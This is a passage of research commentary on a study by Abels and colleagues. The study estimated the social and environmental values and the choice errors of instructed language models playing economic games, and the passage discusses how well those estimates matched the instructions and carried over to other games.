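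Instructions changed the estimates in roughly the intended way. When the researchers told the models to care only about increasing or only about reducing the payoff gap, the estimates of g averaged −0.988 and 0.982, close to the targets of −1 and 1. More moderate instructions worked less well, and a target of −0.5 led to an average of −0.270. The estimates also depended on the game. For models told to care only about the environment, e was 0.985 in the loss-avoidance game and 0.423 in the shared-resource game.

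The combined model predicted new choices better than a model that took the instructed values as given and estimated only the errors, and better than one that estimated the values but assumed almost perfect choice. When Abels and colleagues used the parameters from one game to predict choices in another, their predictions were usually at least as accurate as those made by assuming that the instructed models followed their instructions perfectly. Blanco and colleagues had less success when they used students' envy and guilt weights to predict the same students' choices in other games. But Abels and colleagues carried over the error parameters as well as the values, so their success can't be attributed to the values alone.

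The 0.423 is also ambiguous. The models may have given the environment less weight in that game than their instructions required, or they may have misjudged how their choices would affect the resource in a way that the five error parameters don't capture. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating values and errors together does not establish a unique way to separate them, and their own separation depends partly on what they assume. They require m, e and the reliability of choice to be zero or more, which excludes a fully reversed reading. They also start by expecting choices to be close to optimal, so when the data fit either explanation, the estimates tend to attribute an odd choice to unusual values rather than to a mistake.
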